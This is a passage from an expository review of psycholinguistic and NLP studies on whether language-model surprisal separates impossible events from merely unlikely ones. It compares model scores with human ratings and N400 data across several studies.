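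Online participants rated each sentence's plausibility from 1 to 7. The table covers only the active sentences and shows how often the plausible version of a pair received the higher average rating from people, or the higher score from a model.

| | Possible or impossible (teacher and laptop) | Likely or unlikely (nanny and boy) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 95% |
| MPT | 97% | 84% |
| GPT-J | 93% | 75% |
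| GPT-2 | 95% | 74% |
| RoBERTa | 98% | 78% |
| BERT | 95% | 77% |
| Structured Distributional Model | 90% | at chance |
| Small neural network | 80% | at chance |
| Thematic fit | 73% | 62% |
| Verb–noun association | 66% | at chance |

The perfect human score results partly from the study's design. Kauf and colleagues kept only participants who rated the plausible teacher-and-laptop sentences at least one point higher than the implausible ones. They also averaged at least 18 ratings per sentence, so the score describes a group rather than a typical individual.

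The last four rows are simpler baselines. The Structured Distributional Model, which uses statistics about which nouns appear with which verbs to measure how well a noun fits a role, got 90% of the impossible events right. A small network trained on only a million words got 80%. Both dropped to chance on the unlikely events. Noun-verb statistics are enough to do well on these animacy violations, so high scores in the first column are weak evidence that a model distinguishes possible from impossible events in general.

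Two other collections help explain the gap between the columns. In the first, which has 395 pairs, a person always acts on a thing, but the implausible version is unlikely rather than impossible, such as an actor winning a battle instead of an award. The five models averaged 89% on these pairs, compared with 96% on the impossible events and 78% on the pairs with two living participants. Kauf and colleagues conclude that unlikely events are harder for models even when one participant is inanimate, so animacy cannot fully explain the gap.

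The second collection suggests the opposite. It has 38 pairs such as "The cop is arresting the criminal" and its reverse. People's ratings of the two versions differed by 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost as much as for the teacher-and-laptop pairs (0.78). But the models averaged 85% on these pairs and 96% on the teacher-and-laptop pairs, when they should have done about equally well on both if only the strength of the violation mattered. The collection is small, but the result suggests that models detect animacy violations more easily than other violations that people find about as implausible.

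Each pair behind these figures contains a plausible sentence, so none of the figures compares impossible sentences with unlikely ones. A regression in the same study does, adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. On a normalised scale, the models scored unlikely sentences 0.07 below plausible ones, and impossible sentences 0.13 below unlikely ones. In people's ratings, the two gaps were almost equal, at 0.38 and 0.37. The models therefore did separate impossible from unlikely sentences on average, but most of the sentences the study classed as impossible were animacy violations.

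Model size mattered much more for the unlikely events than for the impossible ones. In a further test of seven left-to-right models, even the smallest did well on impossible events, such as a laptop buying a teacher, while accuracy on unlikely events rose steadily with size. Some of the remaining errors are understandable. Most models failed on the pair about a milliner adorning a fedora, perhaps because "milliner" is a rare word, and people were unsure whether orderlies assist dentists or the reverse. But most of the models also rated "The trainee taught the craftsman" as more likely than "The craftsman taught the trainee", a pair that people found easy.

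### Four categories on one scale

Hu, Sosa and Ullman's materials avoid most of these limitations. They described 70 everyday actions and gave each an ending from every category. For example, a person smashes a pumpkin using a hammer (probable), a boulder (improbable), a leaf (impossible) or a number (inconceivable). A hammer and a leaf are both inanimate, so telling the probable ending from the impossible one depends on physical knowledge, not animacy.

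Hu, Sosa and Ullman first checked whether other people agreed with their categories. They asked 149 people in the United States to sort the events, using the label "nonsense" for the inconceivable ones. Another 50 people rated how likely each event was on a slider from "extremely unlikely" (0) to "extremely likely" (100).

| Category | Sorted as intended | Other common answers | Average likelihood rating |
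|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 96% | | 92.2 |
| Improbable | 55% | probable (36%), impossible (7%) | 45.6 |
| Impossible | 63% | nonsense (24%), improbable (12%) | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | 83% | impossible (16%) | 4.2 |

Guessing would give 25% agreement. Participants agreed least on the two middle categories, improbable and impossible, but seldom confused them with each other. Disagreement over improbable events was mostly about whether they were unusual enough to count as improbable, and disagreement over impossible events was mostly about whether they were nonsense.

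People, however, rated impossible and inconceivable events as almost equally likely, and statistical tests found no difference between the ratings. Yet they usually sorted the two kinds of event into different categories. Hu, Sosa and Ullman conclude that people do not sort events simply by applying cut-offs to how likely they seem. This counts against the simplest version of the view that the categories are points on a single scale.

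The slider may also have been too coarse to show a difference between two events with tiny probabilities. Hu, Sosa and Ullman acknowledge that people might agree on an order if asked to rank such events directly, as people in other studies do for magical feats of varying difficulty.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman tested three sizes of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3, ranging from 124 million to 70 billion parameters. The table shows how much average surprisal per token rose from each category to the next, after adjusting for the frequency of the endings.

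| Model | Probable to improbable | Improbable to impossible | Impossible to inconceivable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1.51 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.52 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 0.87 | 1.23 | 1.51 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 1.19 | 1.31 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion) | 1.16 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| ∞-gram baseline | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.39 |

Every step in the five neural models is statistically significant. The step from improbable to impossible grows with each larger model, while the step from impossible to inconceivable does not. This fits the idea that physical knowledge takes more capacity or more data to learn than the difference between objects and abstractions. But the Llama models also had far more training data than the GPT-2 models, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of capacity and data.

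The last row shows a test of whether simple counting could produce the same result. The ∞-gram model finds the longest stretch of text before a word that also occurs somewhere in its 2.6 trillion tokens, then counts what came next. None of its three steps between categories is statistically significant. If "baking a cake inside" does not occur in those tokens, the model falls back on a shorter phrase such as "cake inside" or "inside", which gives little information about ovens and freezers. A neural network can use what it has learned from similar phrases, such as those about roasting or heating. OLMo, a neural model trained on the same collection of text, did separate the categories, so more data alone does not explain the difference.

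Hu, Sosa and Ullman tested OLMo at ten points in its training, from 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Ungrammatical endings, such as "chilling a drink using onto", separated from the rest first. Improbable endings separated from impossible ones later than probable from improbable or impossible from inconceivable. Young children also tend to call improbable events impossible and learn the difference as they get older. Hu, Sosa and Ullman predict that children will learn to distinguish the impossible from the inconceivable before they learn that difference. However, they caution against equating a model's training with a child's development, and the training result comes from a single model.

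The ungrammatical endings had the highest surprisal in the fully trained models. High surprisal can therefore indicate an inconceivable event or just a grammatical error.

One of the main result's two weaknesses concerns frequency. Inconceivable endings were more common in text than the others, and Hu, Sosa and Ullman argue that this should have lowered their surprisal, making the observed increase more convincing. But in their regression, more frequent endings within a category had higher average surprisal in every model. The likely cause is the averaging described earlier, because rare words split into more pieces and the later pieces lower the average. The result still holds, since the steps in the table remain after adjusting for frequency, but it is not clear that frequency lowered the surprisal of inconceivable endings.

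A more serious weakness is that the improbable events were not very improbable. Their average rating was 45.6, close to the middle of the scale, and baking a cake in an airfryer is fairly ordinary. The impossible events averaged 5.0. The two categories therefore differ greatly in plausibility as well as possibility, as in most of the reading experiments, so surprisal might be higher for impossible events just because it follows plausibility. A stricter test would use possible events that people rate as low as impossible ones, such as the woman saving space by buying a pig.

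An average difference can also have many exceptions. The regression results give a rough estimate of how many items follow the pattern. Dividing a step's t-value by the square root of the number of items gives the size of the step relative to its variation between items. For the step from improbable to impossible events, this is 4.8 / √70 ≈ 0.58 in the smallest GPT-2 and 7.0 / √70 ≈ 0.84 in the largest Llama 3. If the differences follow a bell curve, the impossible ending has the higher surprisal in about 72% of items for the GPT-2 model and 80% for the Llama 3 model.

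The same calculation for probable against improbable events gives about 72% and 76%, close to the 74–84% that Kauf and colleagues found for events involving nannies and boys. Hu, Sosa and Ullman consider their result much stronger. They suggest that models do better with physical events than with social ones, since an actor could easily win a battle in the right story. They may be right, but much of the apparent disagreement could arise because one study reports averages and the other counts pairs.

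Surprisal also predicted people's likelihood ratings across the four categories, more strongly in the Llama models than in GPT-2. Within the impossible and inconceivable categories, though, surprisal varied widely while people rated nearly everything close to zero. Some of this variation may reflect real degrees of impossibility that the slider didn't capture, and some surely comes from differences in wording.

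### Drying your feet with glasses

A model might give an impossible ending high surprisal only because the word has little to do with the rest of the sentence. Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson wrote a set of scenarios in 2000 that reduce this problem. In one, Erik has been wading barefoot in a lake and needs to dry his feet. Depending on the version, he uses his towel, his shirt or his glasses. A shirt would work and glasses would not, but an early statistical measure of word meaning rates the two words as equally unrelated to the rest of the story.

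People found the shirt much more sensible than the glasses, although few would have read about either. Glenberg and Robertson concluded that people understand such sentences by using their physical experience of objects, and that word statistics are not enough.

*Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (Jones, Chang and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with newer models. An affordance is an action that an object makes possible, such as drying with a shirt. BERT and RoBERTa showed no significant difference in surprisal between the shirt and the glasses. GPT-3, a much larger model with 175 billion parameters, gave the glasses significantly higher surprisal (p = 0.003). Its surprisal did not differ significantly between the towel and the shirt, so it was not simply lower for words that often appear with drying.

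Jones and colleagues also collected new ratings from 123 students, on a scale from "virtual nonsense" to "completely sensible". Whether the object suited the task explained 34% of the variation in ratings of the shirt and glasses versions, while GPT-3's surprisal explained 13%. Whether the object suited the task still improved predictions of the ratings after accounting for surprisal, so surprisal did not fully capture what the students were responding to.

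This is a better test of physical knowledge than the laptop and teacher example, because drying your feet with glasses involves no animacy violation. But it is not quite a test of impossibility, since someone could wipe off a little water with them. The study has only 18 scenarios, and a larger study might have found a small effect in BERT and RoBERTa. The measure Glenberg and Robertson used to match the words is also crude by modern standards, and "shirt" may be more closely related to drying than the measure indicates.

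Jones and colleagues leave open whether larger models would close the rest of the gap. They cite a 2012 study that added people's descriptions of how objects look and feel to a statistical model of word meaning. With these descriptions, the model reproduced the human pattern for these scenarios, which suggests that the missing information was partly perceptual. A text-only model could still learn some of it from written descriptions.

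### Asking the model instead

Surprisal is an indirect measure of what a model has learned about events. A researcher could instead ask a chatbot directly whether an event is plausible. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on many of the sentence pairs from the earlier study. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models (Mistral, Falcon and MPT).

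Log-probabilities gave similar results in all three models. Accuracy was between 93% and 97% for distinguishing possible from impossible events, and between 71% and 82% for distinguishing likely from unlikely ones. Instruction tuning usually made little difference, but it reduced Mistral's accuracy on likely versus unlikely events from 82% to 73%.

Answers to direct questions were much less consistent. Falcon and MPT performed at chance on every prompt. The tuned Mistral reached 84% on the unlikely events when it had to choose the more plausible of two sentences, which was better than its log-probabilities did. It scored 50%, or chance, when the prompt defined plausibility and had it judge one sentence at a time. A wrong answer to a direct question may therefore reflect trouble with the question rather than a lack of knowledge about the event.

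These were small models, and stronger ones may answer more reliably. *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) asked newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge how plausible events are in sets of four that differ only in who performs them. In one set, a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina catches a soccer ball by hand on the field. All four events are possible. On the third type, events that are only somewhat implausible, the best model was right 57% of the time. Human judges also disagreed most about these events, and GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.6 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The low score therefore reflects the vagueness of the boundary as much as the models' ability.

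Baghel and colleagues prompted models instead of measuring surprisal, so their results do not show whether surprisal separates events better in newer models. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues point out that access to log-probabilities is becoming more restricted in newer models, so some can only be tested with prompts.

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues also tested whether surprisal changes when the context makes a strange event reasonable, using 100 short scenarios from an experiment on human readers. "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" is anomalous by itself, but it makes sense if the girl has dressed up as a canary for Halloween. In 90–99% of cases, the anomalous word (here "beak") was more probable after a context that explained it than after one that didn't, such as a sentence saying only that the girl was cute.

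The difference was less reliable for whole sentences, at 76–84%. Once a model has processed the word "beak", it adjusts its predictions, and a yellow tail is no longer so unexpected. In some cases, the words after "beak" were even more probable in the anomalous version. Adding up surprisal over a whole sentence can therefore hide a peak at one word. For the swapped pairs in the earlier study, however, whole-sentence scores were more reliable in BERT and RoBERTa than the probability of the verb or the last word.

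### Why a correct ranking does not give a cut-off

Even if a model ranks every pair correctly, its surprisal values may not provide a way to tell whether a single event is impossible. Suppose it gives two pairs of sentences the following surprisal values.

| | Possible version | Impossible version |
|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 12 bits | 15 bits |
| Pair B | 18 bits | 21 bits |

The impossible version is 3 bits higher in both pairs, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. Now suppose someone labels every sentence above a single cut-off as impossible. A cut-off below 15 bits correctly labels the impossible sentence in pair A, but mislabels the possible sentence in pair B, which is at 18 bits. A cut-off above 18 bits labels that sentence correctly but misses the impossible one in pair A. No cut-off labels all four sentences correctly, and the best ones get three right.

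AUROC reflects this problem because it compares every impossible sentence with every possible one, whether or not they belong to the same pair. Here, the impossible sentence has the higher surprisal in three of the four comparisons, so AUROC is 0.75.

The problem gets worse as sentences become more varied. Let d be the constant difference between the two versions of a pair, and let σ be the standard deviation of surprisal between pairs, due to such things as length and rare words. If the variation between pairs follows a bell curve, then

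AUROC = Φ(d / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a difference of 3 bits and a standard deviation of 10, AUROC is Φ(0.21), or about 0.58. That is only slightly better than guessing, although the model still ranks every pair correctly.

Kauf and colleagues found this kind of overlap in real scores. The models' scores for plausible and implausible sentences overlapped substantially, even though the models ranked most of the pairs correctly. When all scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, people's average ratings of plausible and implausible sentences in the teacher-and-laptop group differed by 0.78, while the models' scores differed by 0.19. For the nanny-and-boy group, the differences were 0.38 for people and 0.06 for the models.

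The score of a plausible sentence also correlated with the score of its swapped version, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.95 across the five models. In people's ratings, the correlation was slightly negative. The models' scores therefore depended far more on which words a sentence contained than on who did what to whom. Kauf and colleagues conclude that the raw probability of a description cannot be used directly to measure how plausible the event is.

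Hu, Sosa and Ullman's analysis has the same problem, because it also relies on comparisons within items. Their regression gives each of the 70 phrases its own baseline to remove the differences between, say, baking a cake and smashing a pumpkin, but a lone claim in ordinary text has no such baseline.

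## When does the separation break down?

Surprisal stops separating impossible events from unlikely ones when the impossible sentence stays on topic and the unlikely one does not. For example, a medication cannot discover the cure for a disease, but a guest could. Given pairs like this, language models usually assign the higher probability to the impossible sentence. Michaelov and colleagues found this in models that score almost perfectly on easier versions of the same test. All their impossible sentences are animacy violations.

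### Five versions of one sentence

Typical events are always possible, and the words that describe them are usually closely related to the rest of the sentence. Michaelov and colleagues separated possibility, typicality and relatedness by giving sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the doctor" five different endings.

| Ending | Possible | Typical | Related to the context |
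|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

Neither Kauf and colleagues nor Jones and colleagues paired an off-topic word that makes a sentence unusual but possible with an on-topic word that makes it impossible.

The English sentences come from *Concurrent use of animacy and event-knowledge during comprehension* (Vega-Mendoza, Pickering and Nieuwland, 2021), an experiment on human readers, and were partly adapted from Paczynski and Kuperberg's scenarios. Michaelov and colleagues added a full stop to each sentence and measured pairwise accuracy. They used only base models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. They report 35 models and 154 English pairs in the text, but their results list 40 models, and the scores are only possible with 155 pairs.

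### One model through eight comparisons

Llama 3.1 8B is among the best models on most of the comparisons. The table shows how often it gave the higher probability to the sentence in the first column, along with the lowest and highest scores among all 40 models.

| Should be more probable | Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | All 40 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 100% | 95.5–100% |
| doctor | medication | 98.1% | 85.8–98.1% |
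| doctor | guest | 100% | 93.5–100% |
| doctor | patient | 90.3% | 70.3–90.3% |
| patient | stamp | 97.4% | 87.1–98.7% |
| patient | medication | 79.4% | 69.0–79.4% |
| guest | stamp | 79.4% | 68.4–84.5% |
| guest | medication | 31.0% | 16.8–42.6% |

Llama 3.1 almost never chooses the medication when the right answer is the doctor, but it does so in 107 of the 155 pairs where the right answer is the guest. Guessing doesn't explain this, since it would give 50% with a standard deviation of about 4 points. Llama's probabilities do carry information about those pairs, but they favor the wrong answer so often that reversing all its choices would be right 69% of the time.

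No model reached 50% on this comparison in English. Scores averaged 32% and ranged from 16.8% for Gemma-2-9B to 42.6% for BLOOM-1.7B, which is close enough to 50% that it could be due to chance.

The table also shows that possibility has some effect of its own. The patient and the medication are both related to the context, and the guest and the stamp are both unrelated to it, so relatedness doesn't help in either comparison. Llama 3.1 still scores 79.4% on them.

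A rough calculation puts the two effects on one scale. Suppose that being possible raises a sentence's log-probability by an amount a, that being related raises it by b, and that everything else adds random variation with a standard deviation of 1. If Φ(x) is again the share of a bell curve below x, accuracy should be

- Φ(a) when the two words are equally related to the context,
- Φ(a + b) when only the possible word is related, and
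- Φ(a − b) when only the impossible word is related.

Llama's score of 79.4% gives a ≈ 0.8, where a is the weight of possibility. Its score of 97.4% on "patient" against "stamp" then gives b ≈ 1.1, where b is the weight of relatedness, and its score of 31.0% on "guest" against "medication" gives b ≈ 1.3. Relatedness therefore counts for about one and a half times as much as possibility in these sentences. The ratio would change if the related words were closer to the topic or further from it.

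### The same test in Mandarin

Michaelov and colleagues repeated the test in Mandarin with 25 models and 58 pairs. In one set of sentences, a top student solves, hangs, baffles or restrains a maths problem. Hanging a maths problem is odd but possible. Baffling one is an animacy violation because only something with a mind can be baffled, though the word "baffles" fits the topic.

In Mandarin, scores on pairs such as "hung" and "baffled" ranged from 22.4% to 50% and averaged 34%, about the same as in English. BLOOM-1.7B scored highest in English but lowest in Mandarin. This suggests that many of the differences between models are noise or depend on the particular sentences.

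The models also did poorly in Mandarin when neither word was related to the context. They averaged 55% on pairs such as "hung" and "restrained", compared with 78% on pairs such as "guest" and "stamp" in English, so something other than relatedness must make the Mandarin set hard. The models may have learned less about which Mandarin verbs need a living object, but the test sentences could also be flawed. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that the original study reported no plausibility ratings for the Mandarin sentences, so some of the "possible" ones may seem nearly as strange to a reader as the impossible ones.

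### Relatedness, typicality and frequency

The labels "related" and "typical" are coarse, so Michaelov and colleagues also analysed the English pairs using numerical measures. They measured relatedness with latent semantic analysis, an older statistical method that treats words as similar if they occur in similar texts, and typicality with human plausibility ratings. They then fitted a regression to predict from these measures and the frequency of each word whether a model would get a given pair right.

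They then removed one measure at a time to see how much worse the regression fitted the data. The table gives the resulting χ² values, where a larger value means the measure contributed more. All are statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

| Measure | For the possible word | For the impossible word |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | 176 | 198 |
| Typicality | 129 | 127 |
| Frequency | 394 | 303 |

Accuracy increased with the possible word's value on each of these measures and decreased with the impossible word's. Frequency contributed the most, and Michaelov and colleagues describe it as a possible confound for future work to examine.

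Frequency probably does not explain the drop from 79% to 31%, though. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues used most of their words in two sentences, one on a related topic and one on an unrelated topic, so the four kinds of implausible word have almost the same average frequency. Frequency affects which pairs a model gets wrong, but it cannot favour words like "medication" over words like "stamp" across the whole set, as it could in ordinary text, where frequencies are not balanced in this way.

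### Bigger models and longer training

Some smaller models did better on the guest and the medication than larger ones from the same family. XGLM scored 32.9% with 564 million parameters and 24.5% with 7.5 billion. Gemma's scores also fell between generations, from about 40% in the first to below 20% in the second. Michaelov and colleagues emphasise these cases, but scores also rose slightly with size in their results for Qwen2 (33.5% to 36.1%) and OLMo 2 (34.8% to 39.4%).

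They therefore turned to Pythia, a family of ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Its developers released copies of each model from throughout its training, so researchers can see when an ability appears. The table shows results for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, for which each training step covers about 2 million tokens.

| Training step | Doctor over medication | Guest over stamp | Guest over medication |
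|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| 1,000 | 57.4% | 61.9% | 41.9% |
| 4,000 | 82.6% | 74.2% | 31.6% |
| 16,000 | 91.6% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| 143,000 | 92.9% | 74.8% | 28.4% |

Training made the model worse at the comparison between the guest and the medication. Its score started near chance and fell as the scores on the other two comparisons rose. The model seems to have learned which words belong to a topic at the same time as it learned what doctors do, and later training did not correct the error. The score for the guest over the stamp levelled off early, with no lasting improvement after step 4,000, even though training continued for 35 times as long again.

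Model size made no difference to the score for guest against medication either. The fully trained 14-million-parameter model scored 29.7%, and the 6.9-billion-parameter one scored 28.4%. On doctor against medication, the same models scored 60.6% and 92.9%. The score for guest against medication did not rise meaningfully above chance at any size or stage of training.

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that more data will probably not solve the problem and may make it worse, but they are extrapolating a long way from models with at most 14 billion parameters. Hu, Sosa and Ullman's results suggest that knowledge of physical impossibilities, at least, keeps improving up to 70 billion parameters, although they did not test cases where relatedness and possibility conflict.

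The test is narrow in other ways. It has only 155 English items, all passive sentences that end by naming who or what performed the action, and every impossible item is an animacy violation. It covers only output probabilities, though Lepori and colleagues have since used the same sentences to test hidden states.

### Why the topic outweighs possibility

A word can become more probable just because it belongs to the topic, even if it makes no sense in its place. Michaelov and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Metusalem and colleagues that used a story about someone who visits an art museum and waits in a long line. In other versions, "painting" or "toothbrush" replaced "line". People asked to complete the sentence were equally unlikely to suggest either word, but "painting" produced a smaller N400 than "toothbrush". In 2022, Michaelov and Bergen found the same pattern in language models,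 which gave "painting" the higher probability.

Language models tend to assign lower surprisal to words related to the topic of the preceding text. This matters little when both words being compared are nonsensical, but it becomes a problem when only the nonsensical word is related to the topic. Misra and colleagues (2020) showed a simpler version of the effect when they put the word "airplane" in front of "I wanted to become a", which made BERT more likely to predict "pilot".

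Relatedness is normally a good guide to what comes next, because people seldom change the subject in the middle of a sentence. The typical endings in Michaelov's materials are all related to their contexts. The sentences about guests and medications are so unusual that the model has probably seen neither, so it has to estimate their probabilities from more general patterns. One pattern is that "discovered by the" usually precedes a living thing or an organisation. Another is that texts about diseases often mention medications and seldom mention guests. Llama's scores suggest that the topic pattern is stronger.

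The models might instead have expected a longer phrase, such as "the medication company". The full stop partly rules this out, and Vega-Mendoza and colleagues also avoided words that could easily form part of a plausible compound noun or make sense figuratively.

The hard comparison, between impossible claims that stay on topic and unlikely ones that don't, is fairly close to real use. Someone who writes a false sentence about a disease will probably use medical vocabulary, while true but surprising statements often introduce something from outside the topic. Many earlier tests instead paired off-topic nonsense with typical events, which makes surprisal look better than it is.

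### How people handle the same sentences

Vega-Mendoza and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 40 people as they read these English sentences one word at a time and judged whether each sentence was plausible. The table gives the average results for each kind of ending. The relatedness scores come from latent semantic analysis, and the plausibility ratings come from six other people. A higher voltage means a smaller N400.

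| Kind of ending | Relatedness | Plausibility (1–7) | Judged as intended | N400 (microvolts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.23 | 6.7 | 92% | 3.62 |
| patient | 0.19 | 2.3 | 83% | 2.35 |
| guest | 0.04 | 1.7 | 91% | 1.17 |
| medication | 0.19 | 1.3 | 93% | 0.18 |
| stamp | 0.04 | 1.0 | 99% | −0.55 |

People favored the guest over the medication in both their ratings and their N400 responses, whereas the models gave the medication the higher probability. Animacy (whether a word named something living) changed the N400 by 1.95 microvolts on average, about twice as much as relatedness to the context did (0.96). In Llama's probabilities, relatedness had the larger effect. A second experiment, in which 17 people read the sentences without judging them, found an effect of animacy but not of relatedness, although an experiment that small could easily miss a modest effect.

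The human advantage is less secure than it looks from these averages. People rated both the guest and the medication sentences very implausible, only 0.4 apart on a seven-point scale. When they had to label each sentence plausible or implausible, they rejected the two kinds equally often. The main analyses did not test whether the N400s for these two kinds of word differ. The human results also benefited from selection that the models' results did not. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues removed or rewrote sentences whose ratings did not match their expectations, and the brain recordings in the table include only trials in which people judged the sentence as intended.

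In other recordings, people's brain responses separate the two less clearly. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues point out that, in Paczynski and Kuperberg's original data, living and lifeless words that were unrelated to the context produced almost the same N400. Relatedness made no difference for the lifeless words, so the N400 would not have separated a gravedigger strumming a bass from a drum strumming one. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues suggest that repetition may have influenced these results, because participants read each context twice.

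The Mandarin sentences provide the clearest human parallel to the models' error. In *No semantic illusions in the "Semantic P600" phenomenon*, Chow and Phillips (2013) found that anomalous words produced no extra N400 when they were strongly related to the words before them, whether or not the sentence contained an animacy violation. Chow and Phillips attribute the missing effect to the strong association between the words, combined with a context that did not lead readers to expect any particular word. The anomalous sentences did produce a P600, which Chow and Phillips attribute to their implausible meaning.

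The late response was less consistent in English. In the judgement experiment, words like "stamp" produced a larger posterior positivity than words like "doctor", but words like "medication" did not. Without the judgement task, none of the implausible words produced a larger positivity. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues suspect that the late waves in the judgement experiment reflected the effort of making a decision.

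People therefore share the models' error to some extent, since their first response to a word can also depend on its association with the topic. They usually recover by the time they answer, and reject sentences like the one about the medication 93% of the time. A sentence's surprisal reflects only how well a model predicted the words, with no later judgement to correct it.

### Sentences with the wrong word order

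Factors other than relatedness and frequency can also raise surprisal as much as impossibility does. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) compared grammatical errors, which they call "impossible" language, with odd meanings. They started from 50 ordinary sentences, such as one in which John craves a glass of cold water, and changed the last two words of each in four ways.

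- "Cold beer" is a less common phrase, but nothing is wrong with it.
- "Cold tears" is strange, though tears are drinkable.
- "Cold laptops" breaks a selectional restriction, because nobody can drink a laptop.
- "Water cold" is ungrammatical.

In all eight models, the ungrammatical "water cold" and the strange "cold tears" and "cold laptops" had higher surprisal than "cold beer". But surprisal did not set the ungrammatical version apart from the strange ones. "Cold laptops" had higher surprisal than "water cold" in every model. "Cold tears" had higher surprisal than "water cold" in one model and did not differ significantly from it in the other seven. The values for the different kinds of sentence also overlapped heavily, so no cut-off would identify the ungrammatical ones.

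Leivada and colleagues compare the usual minimal-pair test to judging the salt in a dish from a diner's face. A grimace shows that there is too much salt only if nothing else could be wrong with the food. Their results support this warning against inferring a cause from a surprisal value, but they are weaker evidence that models lack grammatical knowledge. In Hu, Wilcox and colleagues' formula, a string's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar. "Cold water" and "water cold" express the same message, while "cold laptops" expresses one that hardly anyone would want to convey, so the formula would lead us to expect high surprisal for "cold laptops".

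Hu, Sosa and Ullman found the opposite ranking, with the highest surprisal for ungrammatical endings such as "chilling a drink using onto". The type of error may explain the difference. "Water cold" contains the words a reader would expect, in the wrong order, whereas "onto" is unrelated to cold drinks. If so, whether ungrammatical sentences have higher surprisal than inconceivable ones depends on which errors the researchers choose.

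The same data allow a rough comparison between the strange sentences and the ones that break a selectional restriction. Subtracting one estimate from the other gives "cold laptops" a higher surprisal than "cold tears" in all eight models, by 2.3 to 3.5 on the study's scale. So the models separate the two kinds of sentence on average. But tears are liquid, so they are also more related to a glass than laptops are, and the study did not control for relatedness.

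### Two readings of a Turkish sentence

In the tests so far, the words being compared differ in how strongly they are associated with the context. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) avoids much of this problem by using ambiguous Turkish sentences. One translates roughly as "The bodyguard of the fashion model who ran away from reporters was very strong". Either person could have run away, but the fashion model is more likely to have done so. Both people are already in the sentence, so to choose between them a reader has to use knowledge of who tends to run from reporters, not just the topic. Since both readings are possible, the study tests only plausibility.

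Karakaş wrote 40 such sentences. World knowledge favoured the person in the bodyguard's position in half of them and the person in the fashion model's position in the other half. Eighty-six Turkish speakers read the sentences and chose who had done the action. For the language models, Karakaş compared the average log-probability per token of two short continuations, one for each reading. The table shows how often people chose the person in the bodyguard's position and how often the models gave that reading the higher score.

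| | When plausibility favours that person | When it favours the other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.2% | 26.3% | +38.9 points |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled model (1.5 billion parameters) | 60% | 50% | +10 |
| Qwen3 (30 billion parameters) | 70% | 90% | −20 |

None of the three models showed a statistically significant shift in its choices. Qwen3's log-probabilities did shift significantly, but in the wrong direction.

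These results are much weaker than those on the guest and the medication. Qwen3 was tested on only 20 of the sentences. The distilled DeepSeek model was tested on 20 of each kind, and its result is compatible with anything from a shift in the wrong direction to one as large as people's. The scoring method could also hide an effect, because it does not correct for one continuation being more probable than the other for reasons unrelated to the ambiguity. These differences may not cancel out, since the two halves of the test used different sentences. People also had the advantage of answering a direct question about who did what, while the models only had to continue the text.

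## Does model surprisal match human responses to anomalous sentences?

Model surprisal predicts the N400 well, including the larger N400 to implausible words. It predicts the late positivity less well, and it greatly underestimates how long readers take to recover from some difficult sentences. The N400 is often no different for impossible words than for unlikely ones, so predicting it does not make surprisal a good test of impossibility.

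### Surprisal theory

John Hale (2001) and Roger Levy (2008) proposed that the effort of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal:

difficulty of w in context c ∝ −log₂ P(w | c)

Each halving of a word's probability therefore adds the same amount of effort. Levy proposes that readers assign probabilities to many possible interpretations of a sentence, and that surprisal measures the effort of revising those probabilities after each new word.

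Surprisal theory predicts that an impossible word and an unlikely word are equally hard to process if they have the same surprisal. The theory has no separate check for impossibility, so knowing that freezers do not bake cakes can slow a reader down only by making the word "freezer" less probable.

Researchers test the theory by fitting a regression to brain recordings or reading times:

response = β₀ + β₁ · surprisal + controls + error

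The controls include properties such as word frequency, and β₁ is the change in the response for each unit of surprisal. Researchers then fit the equation again without surprisal. If the fit gets worse, surprisal carries information about the response that the controls do not. An equation that fits well overall can still predict poorly for particular types of sentence, so some researchers also check whether it reproduces the differences between types.

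### A close match with the N400

Michaelov and Bergen (2020), in *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?*, used recurrent neural networks, an older kind of language model, to calculate surprisal for the sentences from many published experiments. Surprisal predicted the N400 in a wide range of cases, but not all.

In a larger test in 2024, Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (*Strong Prediction*) recorded the brain activity of 50 people reading sentences with four kinds of ending. The table shows one set of sentences, which begin "It's hard to admit when one is", and the averages for each kind of ending.

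| Ending | Kind | Share of people who supplied the word | Implausibility (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | most expected | 49.8% | 1.4 |
| incorrect | related to the expected word | 2.3% | 1.5 |
| lonely | unrelated to the expected word | 2.3% | 1.5 |
| screened | implausible | 0% | 4.3 |

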